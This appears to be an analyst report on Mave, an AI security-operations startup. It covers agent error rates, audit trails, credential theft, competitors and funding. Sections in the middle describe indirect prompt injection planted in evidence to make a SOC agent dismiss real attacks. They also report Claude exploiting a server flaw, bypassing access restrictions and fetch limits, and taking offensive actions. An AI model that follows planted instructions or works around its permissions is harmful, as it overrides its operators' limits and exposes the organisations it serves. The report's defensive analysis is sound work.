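A customer could measure its analysts' over-reliance on the system by occasionally putting a wrong recommendation in the approval queue, in a test where approving it changes nothing. If analysts approve most of the planted errors, the system is effectively acting alone, and the approval step mostly adds delay.

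Dismissals deserve the same attention as containments. A customer that lets the agent close alerts is letting it act alone on most of them, even if every containment needs approval. An employee whose account is wrongly locked will call the help desk within minutes, but nobody calls about an attack that the agent dismissed. At the error rates assumed in the previous section, and with analysts paid $50 an hour, rechecking random dismissals would cost about $16,000 for each missed attack it found. A company that expects a missed attack to cost more than that should pay for the checks.

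### What an audit trail can correct

Mave's promised record would help most with mistakes a customer can still reverse. If the platform locked the wrong account, an analyst could use the record to see what to unlock and which evidence led to the error. The team could also use it to find other cases with the same fault. If the agent closed a real alert after misreading a time zone, for example, they could search for every other alert it closed on evidence from the same tool. The record also helps settle who was responsible. A security chief in Thurner and colleagues' study raised that question about the analyst, the managers and the vendor.

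A record of the agent's actions cannot recover stolen data or the sales lost while a payment server was down. It also doesn't alert anyone. At the 20,000 queries a day estimated earlier, it would be far too long to read in full, so errors stay hidden unless someone looks for them or software samples the entries. The record also covers only what the agent did, so a reviewer has to notice that a log the agent never opened is missing.

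The agent's written reasons can be sensible even when its action is not. In its September 2026 assessment of several cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic edited one transcript to make it clearer to Claude Mythos 5 that it was not in a simulation. The model acknowledged a greater possibility of real-world harm but still took offensive actions. An auditor who looked only for signs that the model had considered the risk would have found them. The agent's queries, the evidence returned and its commands are a better basis for judging a decision than its explanation.

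Checking an action before it runs can prevent harm that a record would only document. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier, a model trained to sort inputs into categories, that monitors for attempts to break out of a test environment. When it flags one, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. A security platform could use a similar check for containment, such as blocking any command that would disable an administrator's account or affect more than a few machines. Ordinary code can enforce many such limits without a model, for instance by counting the affected machines, and misleading text in a log can't change that count.

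### Instructions planted in the evidence

An investigating agent has to read text that attackers may have written, including suspicious emails and the names and messages chosen by outsiders that logs often record. In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in data that the agent will read, hoping the agent will follow them. This can work because language models receive their orders and the material they are examining as one stream of text, and they can confuse the two.

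A successful injection could lead a SOC agent to dismiss a real attack, contain something harmless, or send information where it should not go. Dismissing a real attack is probably the most useful of these errors to an intruder and the hardest to notice. Requiring approval for containment does not prevent it, because the agent can dismiss an attack without taking any action that needs approval.

Participants in the interview study brought up prompt injection without being asked, and one analyst said that no reliable defense existed yet. An engineer considered the risk high for publicly accessible models and lower for private ones. But keeping the agent private gives a SOC little protection, because anybody who can send the company an email or a web request can get text to the agent, even if the model runs on the company's own servers.

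CrowdStrike reports that attackers have injected malicious prompts into AI tools at more than 90 organizations to generate commands for stealing passwords and cryptocurrency. It does not say that any of these tools was a SOC agent, so the figure shows attackers' interest in the method but not how often it would work against a platform like Mave's.

The available defenses reduce the risk but do not remove it. Anthropic's guide to its browser agent, Claude in Chrome, warns that "The risk is not zero" even with its safeguards. One classifier screens incoming content for injection attempts, and another checks every action before it runs. When either flags a risk, the software blocks the action or pauses it for the user's approval.

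An attacker can improve the odds by trying repeatedly. If a filter caught 95% of planted texts, an attacker who made 20 independent attempts would have about a 64% chance of getting at least one through. The failed attempts would also leave about 19 warnings, so a SOC should treat even a blocked injection as evidence of an attack and have a person review any alert that contains one.

Limiting what a deceived agent can do is more dependable than trying to keep it from being deceived. One model could read the email and return only fixed fields, such as the sender, links and attachment type, so that the agent making the decision never sees the original wording. This loses some detail, and a cleverly written email might still influence the fields. The platform can also require evidence from a second tool before it closes an alert. Text in an email might mislead an agent into judging the email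 harmless, but it would not remove the EDR's record of a strange program.

Mave has not described its defenses against injection. A buyer could ask to test them during a pilot by planting text meant to change the system's verdict on a simulated attack.

### Agents that work around their limits

An agent can also exceed its authority without an attacker's help. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes Claude acting on real websites in ways its developers had not intended. In some cases it exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, and in others it submitted a sensitive form when it should not have. It also got around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to avoid limits in its tool for fetching web pages. Some of the websites belonged to American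 federal, state or local agencies.

Anthropic says the cases had minimal real-world impact and were much less serious than the cybersecurity incidents it had reported earlier. It still cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, according to *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026). According to PyTorchKR's Korean summary of the report (2026), Anthropic calls most of the behavior "persistence", meaning that Claude went around obstacles instead of stopping when it could not finish a task as given. Anthropic thinks clearer limits on targets, permitted actions and networks might have prevented some of the failures, according to the same summary, but also expects ambiguous tasks in everyday use.

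The cases did not involve a commercial SOC product, and Mave has not said whether it uses Claude. But investigations give an agent many chances to persist in this way. Suppose the mail system refuses a query because the agent lacks permission, and an earlier search has turned up an administrator's password in a log. An agent trying to finish the investigation might use the password. The safe response is to report that it could not read the mail log and leave the question open. A vendor that rewards its agents for completed investigations could unintentionally train them not to respond this way.

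Customers therefore need to enforce their rules in the connected tools as well as in the agent's instructions. If a credential lacks permission to disable administrators' accounts, the agent can't use it to disable them by mistake. A written instruction is weaker because it depends on the model following it. The platform should also remove passwords and tokens from search results before the agent reads the results, because the agent has no legitimate need to use those secrets.

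### Theft of the platform's credentials

An investigation platform needs a set of credentials for each tool it queries. These are usually tokens, like the one stolen from the designer, but issued to a program instead of a person's browser. A vendor with 40 customers and 12 tools at each would hold 480 sets of credentials. An attacker who stole them could get into all 40 customers' tools without breaking into each customer separately.

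An attacker exploited this kind of access in August 2025 through Drift, an AI chat agent owned by the sales software company Salesloft. Businesses had connected Drift to Salesforce, where they kept customer records, using access tokens that Drift held. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), Google's account of the case, reports that from at least 8 to 18 August, the attacker used stolen tokens to export large volumes of data from many companies' Salesforce systems. The attacker then searched the data for passwords and for keys to other services, including Amazon's cloud. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organizations.

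Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's tokens for the connection on 20 August, 12 days after the earliest known theft. On 28 August, Google announced that the attacker had also taken tokens for Drift's email connection and used them on 9 August to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Google advised every Drift customer to treat any token stored in or connected to Drift as potentially compromised, replace it, and search the connected systems for signs of intrusion.

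The attacker used valid tokens, not a flaw in Salesforce's core platform, so the requests carried the same authority as Drift's own. Mave leaves security data in place, which avoids creating a central copy of every customer's logs for attackers to target. That would not have helped here, because the Salesforce records were also still in the customers' own systems when the thief took them. The attacker needed access to those systems, and a federated platform has to hold more access than most software does.

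The consequences could be worse with a security platform. Drift's tokens exposed sales records and some mail, while Mave's could give access to identity records, mail logs, cloud logs and the EDR. An intruder could see which alerts the SOC was investigating and learn whether anyone had noticed the intrusion. If the credentials also allowed containment, the intruder could lock the security team out of its own accounts during an attack.

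Customers can limit the damage by giving the platform separate credentials for reading and for acting, each with only the permissions it needs. Tokens that expire within an hour are less useful to a thief than tokens that last for months, but the platform needs another secret to renew them, and that secret also needs protection. A customer may be able to keep the secrets in its own vault and give the platform access to them for each investigation.

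Restricting tokens to the vendor's network addresses would help stop a thief from using stolen tokens elsewhere. Google's list of addresses linked to the Drift attacker includes rented cloud servers and Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from, so the restriction might well have blocked many of the attacker's requests. It would not stop an intruder working inside the vendor's systems.

The customer should also monitor the platform as it would any employee with broad access. If an agent usually makes about 20 small queries per alert, a sudden export of every user record would stand out. The alarm for such an export has to run where the platform cannot switch it off. The Drift case supports keeping the logs separate too. The attacker deleted the query jobs, but Salesforce's logs survived, and Google told the affected companies to use them to find out what had been taken. If the platform's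 own audit trail is the only record of its actions, an intruder who controls the platform may be able to alter that record.

Revoking stolen credentials would also stop the platform from investigating, perhaps just when the customer most needs to know what the thief did. A company that had given up its SIEM and cut its junior analysts would then be in serious trouble. Such a company needs a current list of every token the platform holds, staff who have practiced revoking them, and enough people who can still query the tools by hand.

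## Who competes with Mave, and what could protect its business?

Mave competes with other startups that sell AI investigation and with the large suppliers whose tools its platform has to query. Several of the startups have raised more money than Mave, and at least three of them also offer to work on security data without moving it.

Mate Security, a competitor whose founders came from Microsoft and the cloud security company Wiz, raised a $35 million Series A in July 2026. That took its total funding past $50 million, according to Adebayo's *Mate Security crosses $50M in funding* (2026). Mate argues that agents need to know how an organization works, as well as what its alerts contain, before anyone can trust their decisions. Microsoft, whose tools Mave probably has to query, has a stake in Mate through its venture fund, M12.

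Corma, founded in 2025 like Mave, trains its own AI models for defense. It left stealth in August 2026 with $60 million in seed funding (Forlini, *Corma raises $60M from Sequoia, Khosla Ventures*, 2026). Fourteen weeks later it raised another $125 million at a $1 billion valuation (Deutscher, *Corma raises $125M to train cybersecurity-optimized foundation models*, 2026).

The companies closest to Mave in design are 7AI, Vega and Tuskira. 7AI announced a "Federated SIEM" in *Building a foundation for AI in security* (2026), with agents that query a customer's existing SIEM, cloud platforms and data lakes (large stores of raw data) without duplicating anything. Vega says it moves the computing to the data. Tuskira runs its detection rules where the logs already are, so it can raise alerts as well as investigate them, according to Help Net Security's *Tuskira replaces centralized detection model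 with real-time, distributed approach*.

The established suppliers build on data they already hold. CrowdStrike sells AI agents on top of its endpoint software. Its 2026 paper, *The Architecture of Agentic Defense*, sets out a plan to link the company's separate data stores in one layer that the agents can search. Splunk, which Cisco owns, prefers a central index and treats federated search as a supplement.

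| Company | What it sells | Where the customer's data stays | Money raised | Published evidence of performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mave | Agents that investigate alerts and can respond | In the customer's tools | $34 million by October 2026 | Claims about speed and coverage |
| Mate Security | Agents that use knowledge about the organization | Unclear for logs; Mate builds its own layer of context | Over $50 million by July 2026 | Sales growth only |
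| Corma | AI models trained for defense | Corma takes in data from the customer's tools | $185 million by November 2026 | Its own benchmark; a claimed 94% cut in response times |
| 7AI | Agents and a federated SIEM | Where the customer keeps it, or in 7AI's data lake | $130 million Series A in 2025 | Over 9 million investigations |
| Vega | Federated detection and analysis | In existing stores | Not given in its product posts | Descriptions of the design |
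| Tuskira | Federated detection, triage and response | In existing stores | Not given with the launch | Praise from one unnamed customer |
| CrowdStrike | Endpoint protection and other tools, with agents | Mainly in CrowdStrike's own stores | Publicly traded | Claims about speed |
| Splunk | A SIEM | Mainly in Splunk's index | Part of Cisco | Argues that a central index is faster to search |

None of this evidence comes from an independent test, and little of it concerns accuracy. 7AI's nine million investigations since February 2025 average roughly 16,000 a day across all its customers, which is good evidence that companies use the product. 7AI also says it has saved analysts more than a million hours. If both totals cover the same period, that is about seven minutes per investigation, which is believable and well below the 15 to 30 minutes that Elastic claims. But time saved doesn't measure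 accuracy, since an agent that closed every alert unread would save even more.

Corma has at least published a test, in which several general-purpose models tried to break into a simulated company network. The models installed a malicious file in 85% of runs, but found only 12% of those files when they had to search for them. Corma also reports that its own model beat GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 on the DefenseBench V5 benchmark. Because Corma sells a product meant to fix the weakness it measured, another laboratory would need to repeat the work before buyers could rely on it. Searching a network for a hidden file is also closer to threat hunting than to judging alerts, and models were much better at judging alerts in the research described earlier.

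CrowdStrike says its agents' analysis "executes in milliseconds". A language model couldn't run a chain of queries like the one in the designer's case nearly that fast, so the figure probably describes a simpler kind of scoring. Much of the same post is in the future tense, and CrowdStrike ends it by advising customers to base purchases only on features already available.

### How $34 million compares

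Investors put $1.8 billion into 59 deals with security operations companies in the first quarter of 2026, according to *Cybersecurity VC Trends*, a report by the data company PitchBook (Zabelin and Allaway, 2026). PitchBook's figure for the third quarter of 2025 was $670 million, as cited in Crowdfund Insider's *Cybersecurity Venture Capital Activity Declined Sharply in Q3 2025* (2025). The average deal in the first quarter of 2026 was about $31 million, so Mave's $28 million Series A was ordinary in size for the field.

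These totals are rough because sources define the category differently. PitchBook includes SIEM and orchestration products. *Cybersecurity Mid-Year Market Review* (2026), from the investment bank Momentum Cyber, counts 26 security operations financings in the first half of the year, fewer than half of what PitchBook found in three months. It lists Tenex, which sells AI-driven security operations, under "AI security" instead. According to Software Strategies Blog, 28 companies in a narrower category, threat detection and SOC automation, raised $1.2 billion in 2025. They averaged about $43 million each, somewhat more than Mave has raised in total.

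Mave looks better funded compared with all young security companies. Momentum Cyber puts the combined median for seed and Series A rounds at $7.6 million and the median Series B at $27.5 million, so Mave's Series A was about the size of a typical Series B. But large early rounds have become common. In Help Net Security's *AI agents are changing where cybersecurity seed funding lands* (2026), the investment firm DataTribe reports that the gap between the money invested and the number of companies receiving it is the widest in eight years of tracking.

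Funding in Israel is concentrated in the same way. Israeli security companies raised $5.1 billion in 96 rounds between January and early December 2026, according to a report by the venture firm YL Ventures, summarized in Globes' *Israeli cybersecurity startups raise $5.1b in 2026* (2026). They raised the same amount in all of 2025, but over 136 rounds. The average 2026 round was $53 million, or about $33 million without the five largest, which totaled $2.06 billion. CTech counted at least $2.425 billion raised by at least 26 startups in the third quarter alone, according to IsraelValley's *L'écosystème israélien de la cybersécurité confirme sa position dominante* (2026). Mave announced its round three weeks after that quarter ended.

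Mave's $6 million seed round was below the Israeli average, which was $9.5 million in 2025 and $10.8 million in 2026. Staying in stealth through its Series A was less unusual. YL Ventures found 16 Israeli companies that had raised money beyond the seed stage in 2026 before disclosing what they did, up from nine the year before. One of them, Bay, came out of stealth after about six months with $3 million in annual recurring revenue. Mave has not disclosed a comparable figure.

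Better-funded competitors can afford to charge less. If a rival offered a service like Mave's for $500,000 a year instead of $1 million, it would give up $25 million a year across 50 customers. Corma has raised enough to cover that loss of revenue for several years if it spent the money on little else. Mave could not match the price for much more than a year.

### The value of working across suppliers

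Mave's main commercial argument is that its platform works regardless of whose tools a customer owns. A large company may use CrowdStrike on its laptops, Microsoft for mail and Amazon for its cloud systems, and an investigation often needs evidence from all three. Each supplier has more reason to make its agent work well with its own data than with a competitor's. PitchBook's *AI Propels Next Phase of Cybersecurity Investment* (2025) describes cybersecurity as one of the most fragmented parts of business software, and that fragmentation favors a company in Mave's position.

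The other half of the argument is that customers don't need another data store. 7AI reports that three in five of the customers its author spoke to in 2026 wanted to stop putting everything into their SIEM. 7AI profits from that answer and does not say how many customers it asked, but the finding is consistent with complaints about storage costs that even SIEM vendors now make. Avoiding another data store also shortens Mave's sales process, because a customer can try the platform without first moving years of logs.

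But the fragmentation may not last. In the same note, PitchBook expects large companies to move toward unified suites, because running dozens of separate products is expensive and difficult. The biggest suppliers are also buying the products they lack. In November 2026 CrowdStrike agreed to pay $43.9 billion for Zscaler, which sells cloud-based network security, as Jones reported in *CrowdStrike to acquire Zscaler for $43.9 billion amid turbulent threat environment* (2026). A customer of both companies would then get its laptop and network evidence from one supplier, which also sells an agent to investigate it.

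However, bringing security products under one owner does not quickly unify their data. Even Microsoft's own products still use different names for the same user in their logs. Large companies also keep acquiring other companies, along with their security tools. Mave's neutrality should therefore be worth most to the very large organizations it says it is signing, and least to a medium-sized firm that buys nearly everything from Microsoft.

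### Dependence on other companies' APIs

Mave's agents can investigate only the data that other companies' APIs provide, and some of those companies sell competing agents. They could favor their own agents by allowing fewer API calls, charging for calls, leaving useful fields out of the results, or forbidding competing uses in their terms.

Salesforce did something like this in 2025 with Slack, its workplace messaging service. Its new terms barred outside programs from copying and keeping messages in bulk, even for customers who wanted them to, and it sharply limited how fast many of those programs could read messages. The changes hurt companies such as Glean, which sells AI search across a customer's office software, while Salesforce was promoting its own AI search. Slack is not a security tool, so the case is better evidence of what a supplier can do than of what CrowdStrike or Microsoft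 will do.

A ban on copying would hurt Mave less than it would hurt a company that builds its own index, but a limit on calls would hurt Mave more. Fees would have to be high to matter. The platform would make 7.3 million calls a year for a customer with 1,000 alerts, based on the earlier estimate of 20,000 calls a day. A fee of a tenth of a cent per call would add $7,300 to the cost of serving a $1 million contract, and a fee of one cent would add $73,000. A fee of ten cents would add $730,000, and the contract would make no sense.

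Customers give Mave some protection, because they own the records and can refuse to buy a tool that locks them away. A Fortune 50 company that spends millions with a supplier can write API access into its contract. Suppliers also need access to one another's APIs. CrowdStrike wants its agents to act across identity, cloud and endpoint systems, which will often mean calling other companies' APIs, so it would risk retaliation if it closed its own. These pressures make an outright cutoff unlikely, but they protect Mave less from small disadvantages, such as a supplier giving its own agent a new type of record a year before adding it to the API.

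Mave's largest commercial risk is that suppliers could restrict access to the logs it queries. Mave offers to make a central log store, or SIEM, unnecessary, but a customer that still copies its most important logs to one would partly reduce this risk, because Mave could query the copies instead.

### A design that others share

Federated querying gives Mave little protection by itself. 7AI announced its version more than two months before Mave left stealth, and Vega and Tuskira also sell versions. YL Ventures argues that young companies can now build products so quickly with AI tools that competition in a new market can intensify within months. It also says a strong technical team is less of an advantage than it used to be. PitchBook observed in September 2026 that security chiefs were seeing more lookalike products and were less sure what to buy.

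Several competitors are relying on accumulated knowledge of each customer instead. 7AI's agents share a "Context Graph", a model of what is normal at each customer, which the company says improves with every investigation. Mate Security is built around a similar idea. Torq, an Israeli company that sells an AI platform for SOCs, bought Jit for $100 million in May 2026, and Momentum Cyber says Torq did so for Jit's context graph. If such a model works, a customer that switches suppliers would lose months of learning.

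Mave may find it harder to hold customers this way, because a platform that stores little is easy to replace as well as install. It could still learn from analysts' corrections and from how each customer wants its alerts handled. That knowledge can be valuable, as Elastic found when it gave its agents the history of similar cases. But if the history sits in the customer's own case system, a competitor's agent could read it too. Mave would have to keep at least some of what it learns to itself and explain to customers what it keeps.

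Reliable evidence of accuracy might protect Mave better than its design or its memory. None of the competitors in the table has shown how many real attacks its product misses. If a startup let an outside laboratory measure this and did well, a lookalike could not match that evidence in a few months.

### Building the system in-house

A customer can also connect a general AI model to its tools itself instead of buying Mave, as Elastic's security team did. Suppose it investigates 1,000 alerts a day and spends $1 on models for each, or $365,000 a year. If an engineer costs $200,000 a year, building is cheaper than a $1 million annual contract only if three or fewer engineers can create and maintain the system. If the customer would also have to pay for models under the Mave contract, building is cheaper with fewer than five engineers.

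Three engineers might well build a working prototype for a handful of tools. Keeping a dozen connections running is harder, because suppliers change their APIs and log formats, and an agent that loses access to the mail log without anyone noticing will start closing alerts it should not. Someone also has to test the agent against planted attacks each time the model changes. Mave can spread the cost of this work across all its customers, while a company that builds its own agent pays for all of it. But that company would keep control of its credentials and could choose any model.

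Suppliers are making it easier for customers to build their own agents. 7AI sells 7AI Build, a kit that lets customers and partners create agents on its platform, and CrowdStrike has announced a similar product, AgentWorks, in which security teams would describe an agent in plain language. The companies that make the general models are also moving closer to security. Anthropic bought a cybersecurity startup in October 2026, according to Coker's *Cybersecurity M&A Roundup* (2026), and Momentum Cyber lists OpenAI's June purchase of Ona under AI security. If a model maker sold a finished investigation agent, Mave could be competing with the supplier of its own models.

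Better general models would help Mave too, if it can switch to them easily. They threaten it mainly by making what it adds seem smaller. The work of connecting to each tool, matching records and handling failed queries remains hard to replace, and the research on agents' mistakes suggests that this work matters a great deal. The largest banks and technology companies may still prefer to do it themselves, but an organization that already struggles to staff its SOC probably won't.

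### Growth, sale or closure

A startup like Mave usually ends up growing on its own, selling itself to a larger company or closing. The Trident Radar's *2025 Cyber Funding Roundup* counted 1,170 venture deals in cybersecurity in 2025, 599 acquisitions and buyouts, and 190 shutdowns. These numbers are not a young company's odds, because many of the companies sold were old or large, some of the venture deals were accelerator programs in which no money changed hands, and startups often close without telling anybody. Momentum Cyber counted only 400 acquisitions that year, but even that is more than twice the number of recorded shutdowns.

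Tenex is an example of independent growth. It raised $250 million in March 2026 at a valuation above $1 billion, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google Partner Tenex Raises $250 Million for AI Security Tools* (2026). Most companies never raise a round that large. Daylight, a startup closer to Mave's size, combines AI with human analysts in a managed service and connects to customers' tools through APIs, according to Sacra's *Daylight*. It had raised $40 million by November 2025, including a $33 million Series A.

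Recent buyers in this market have been filling gaps in larger platforms. Besides Torq's purchase of Jit, the data company Databricks bought Panther, which makes a cloud-based SIEM, in June 2026. A month later Cribl, which routes logs between systems, agreed to buy CardinalOps, which develops AI agents that write and improve detection rules, as Whiting reported in *Cribl Acquires CardinalOps In Move To Expand Into Security Operations* (2026). Cribl did not disclose the price. Palmer's *Cybersecurity M&A Roundup* (2026) describes bringing AI tools in-house as a defining theme of much of the year's dealmaking.

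The people who built a company don't always do well when it is sold. Momentum Cyber counted 219 security acquisitions in the first half of 2026, and the median price was $90 million among the 36 whose price was disclosed. Small deals are the least likely to have a disclosed price, so the typical price was probably lower. If Mave's Series A investors own 20% of the company, as the lower of the two valuations estimated earlier implies, their share of a $90 million sale would be $18 million, less than the $28 million they invested. Venture investors usually have the right to take their money back first, which would leave $62 million for the seed investors, founders and employees.

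A sale could also weaken Mave's connections to other companies' security tools. If CrowdStrike or Microsoft bought Mave, the new owner would have less reason to keep improving connections to its competitors' tools, and those competitors would have less reason to cooperate. A customer that chose Mave for its neutrality should ask for the right to end its contract if Mave is sold.

If Mave closed, its customers would suffer less damage than those of a failed SIEM vendor, because their logs would still be in the tools that produced them. They would lose the agents and whatever knowledge Mave had kept about their systems. They would also have to revoke every credential the platform held, preferably while Mave still had staff to confirm what those were.
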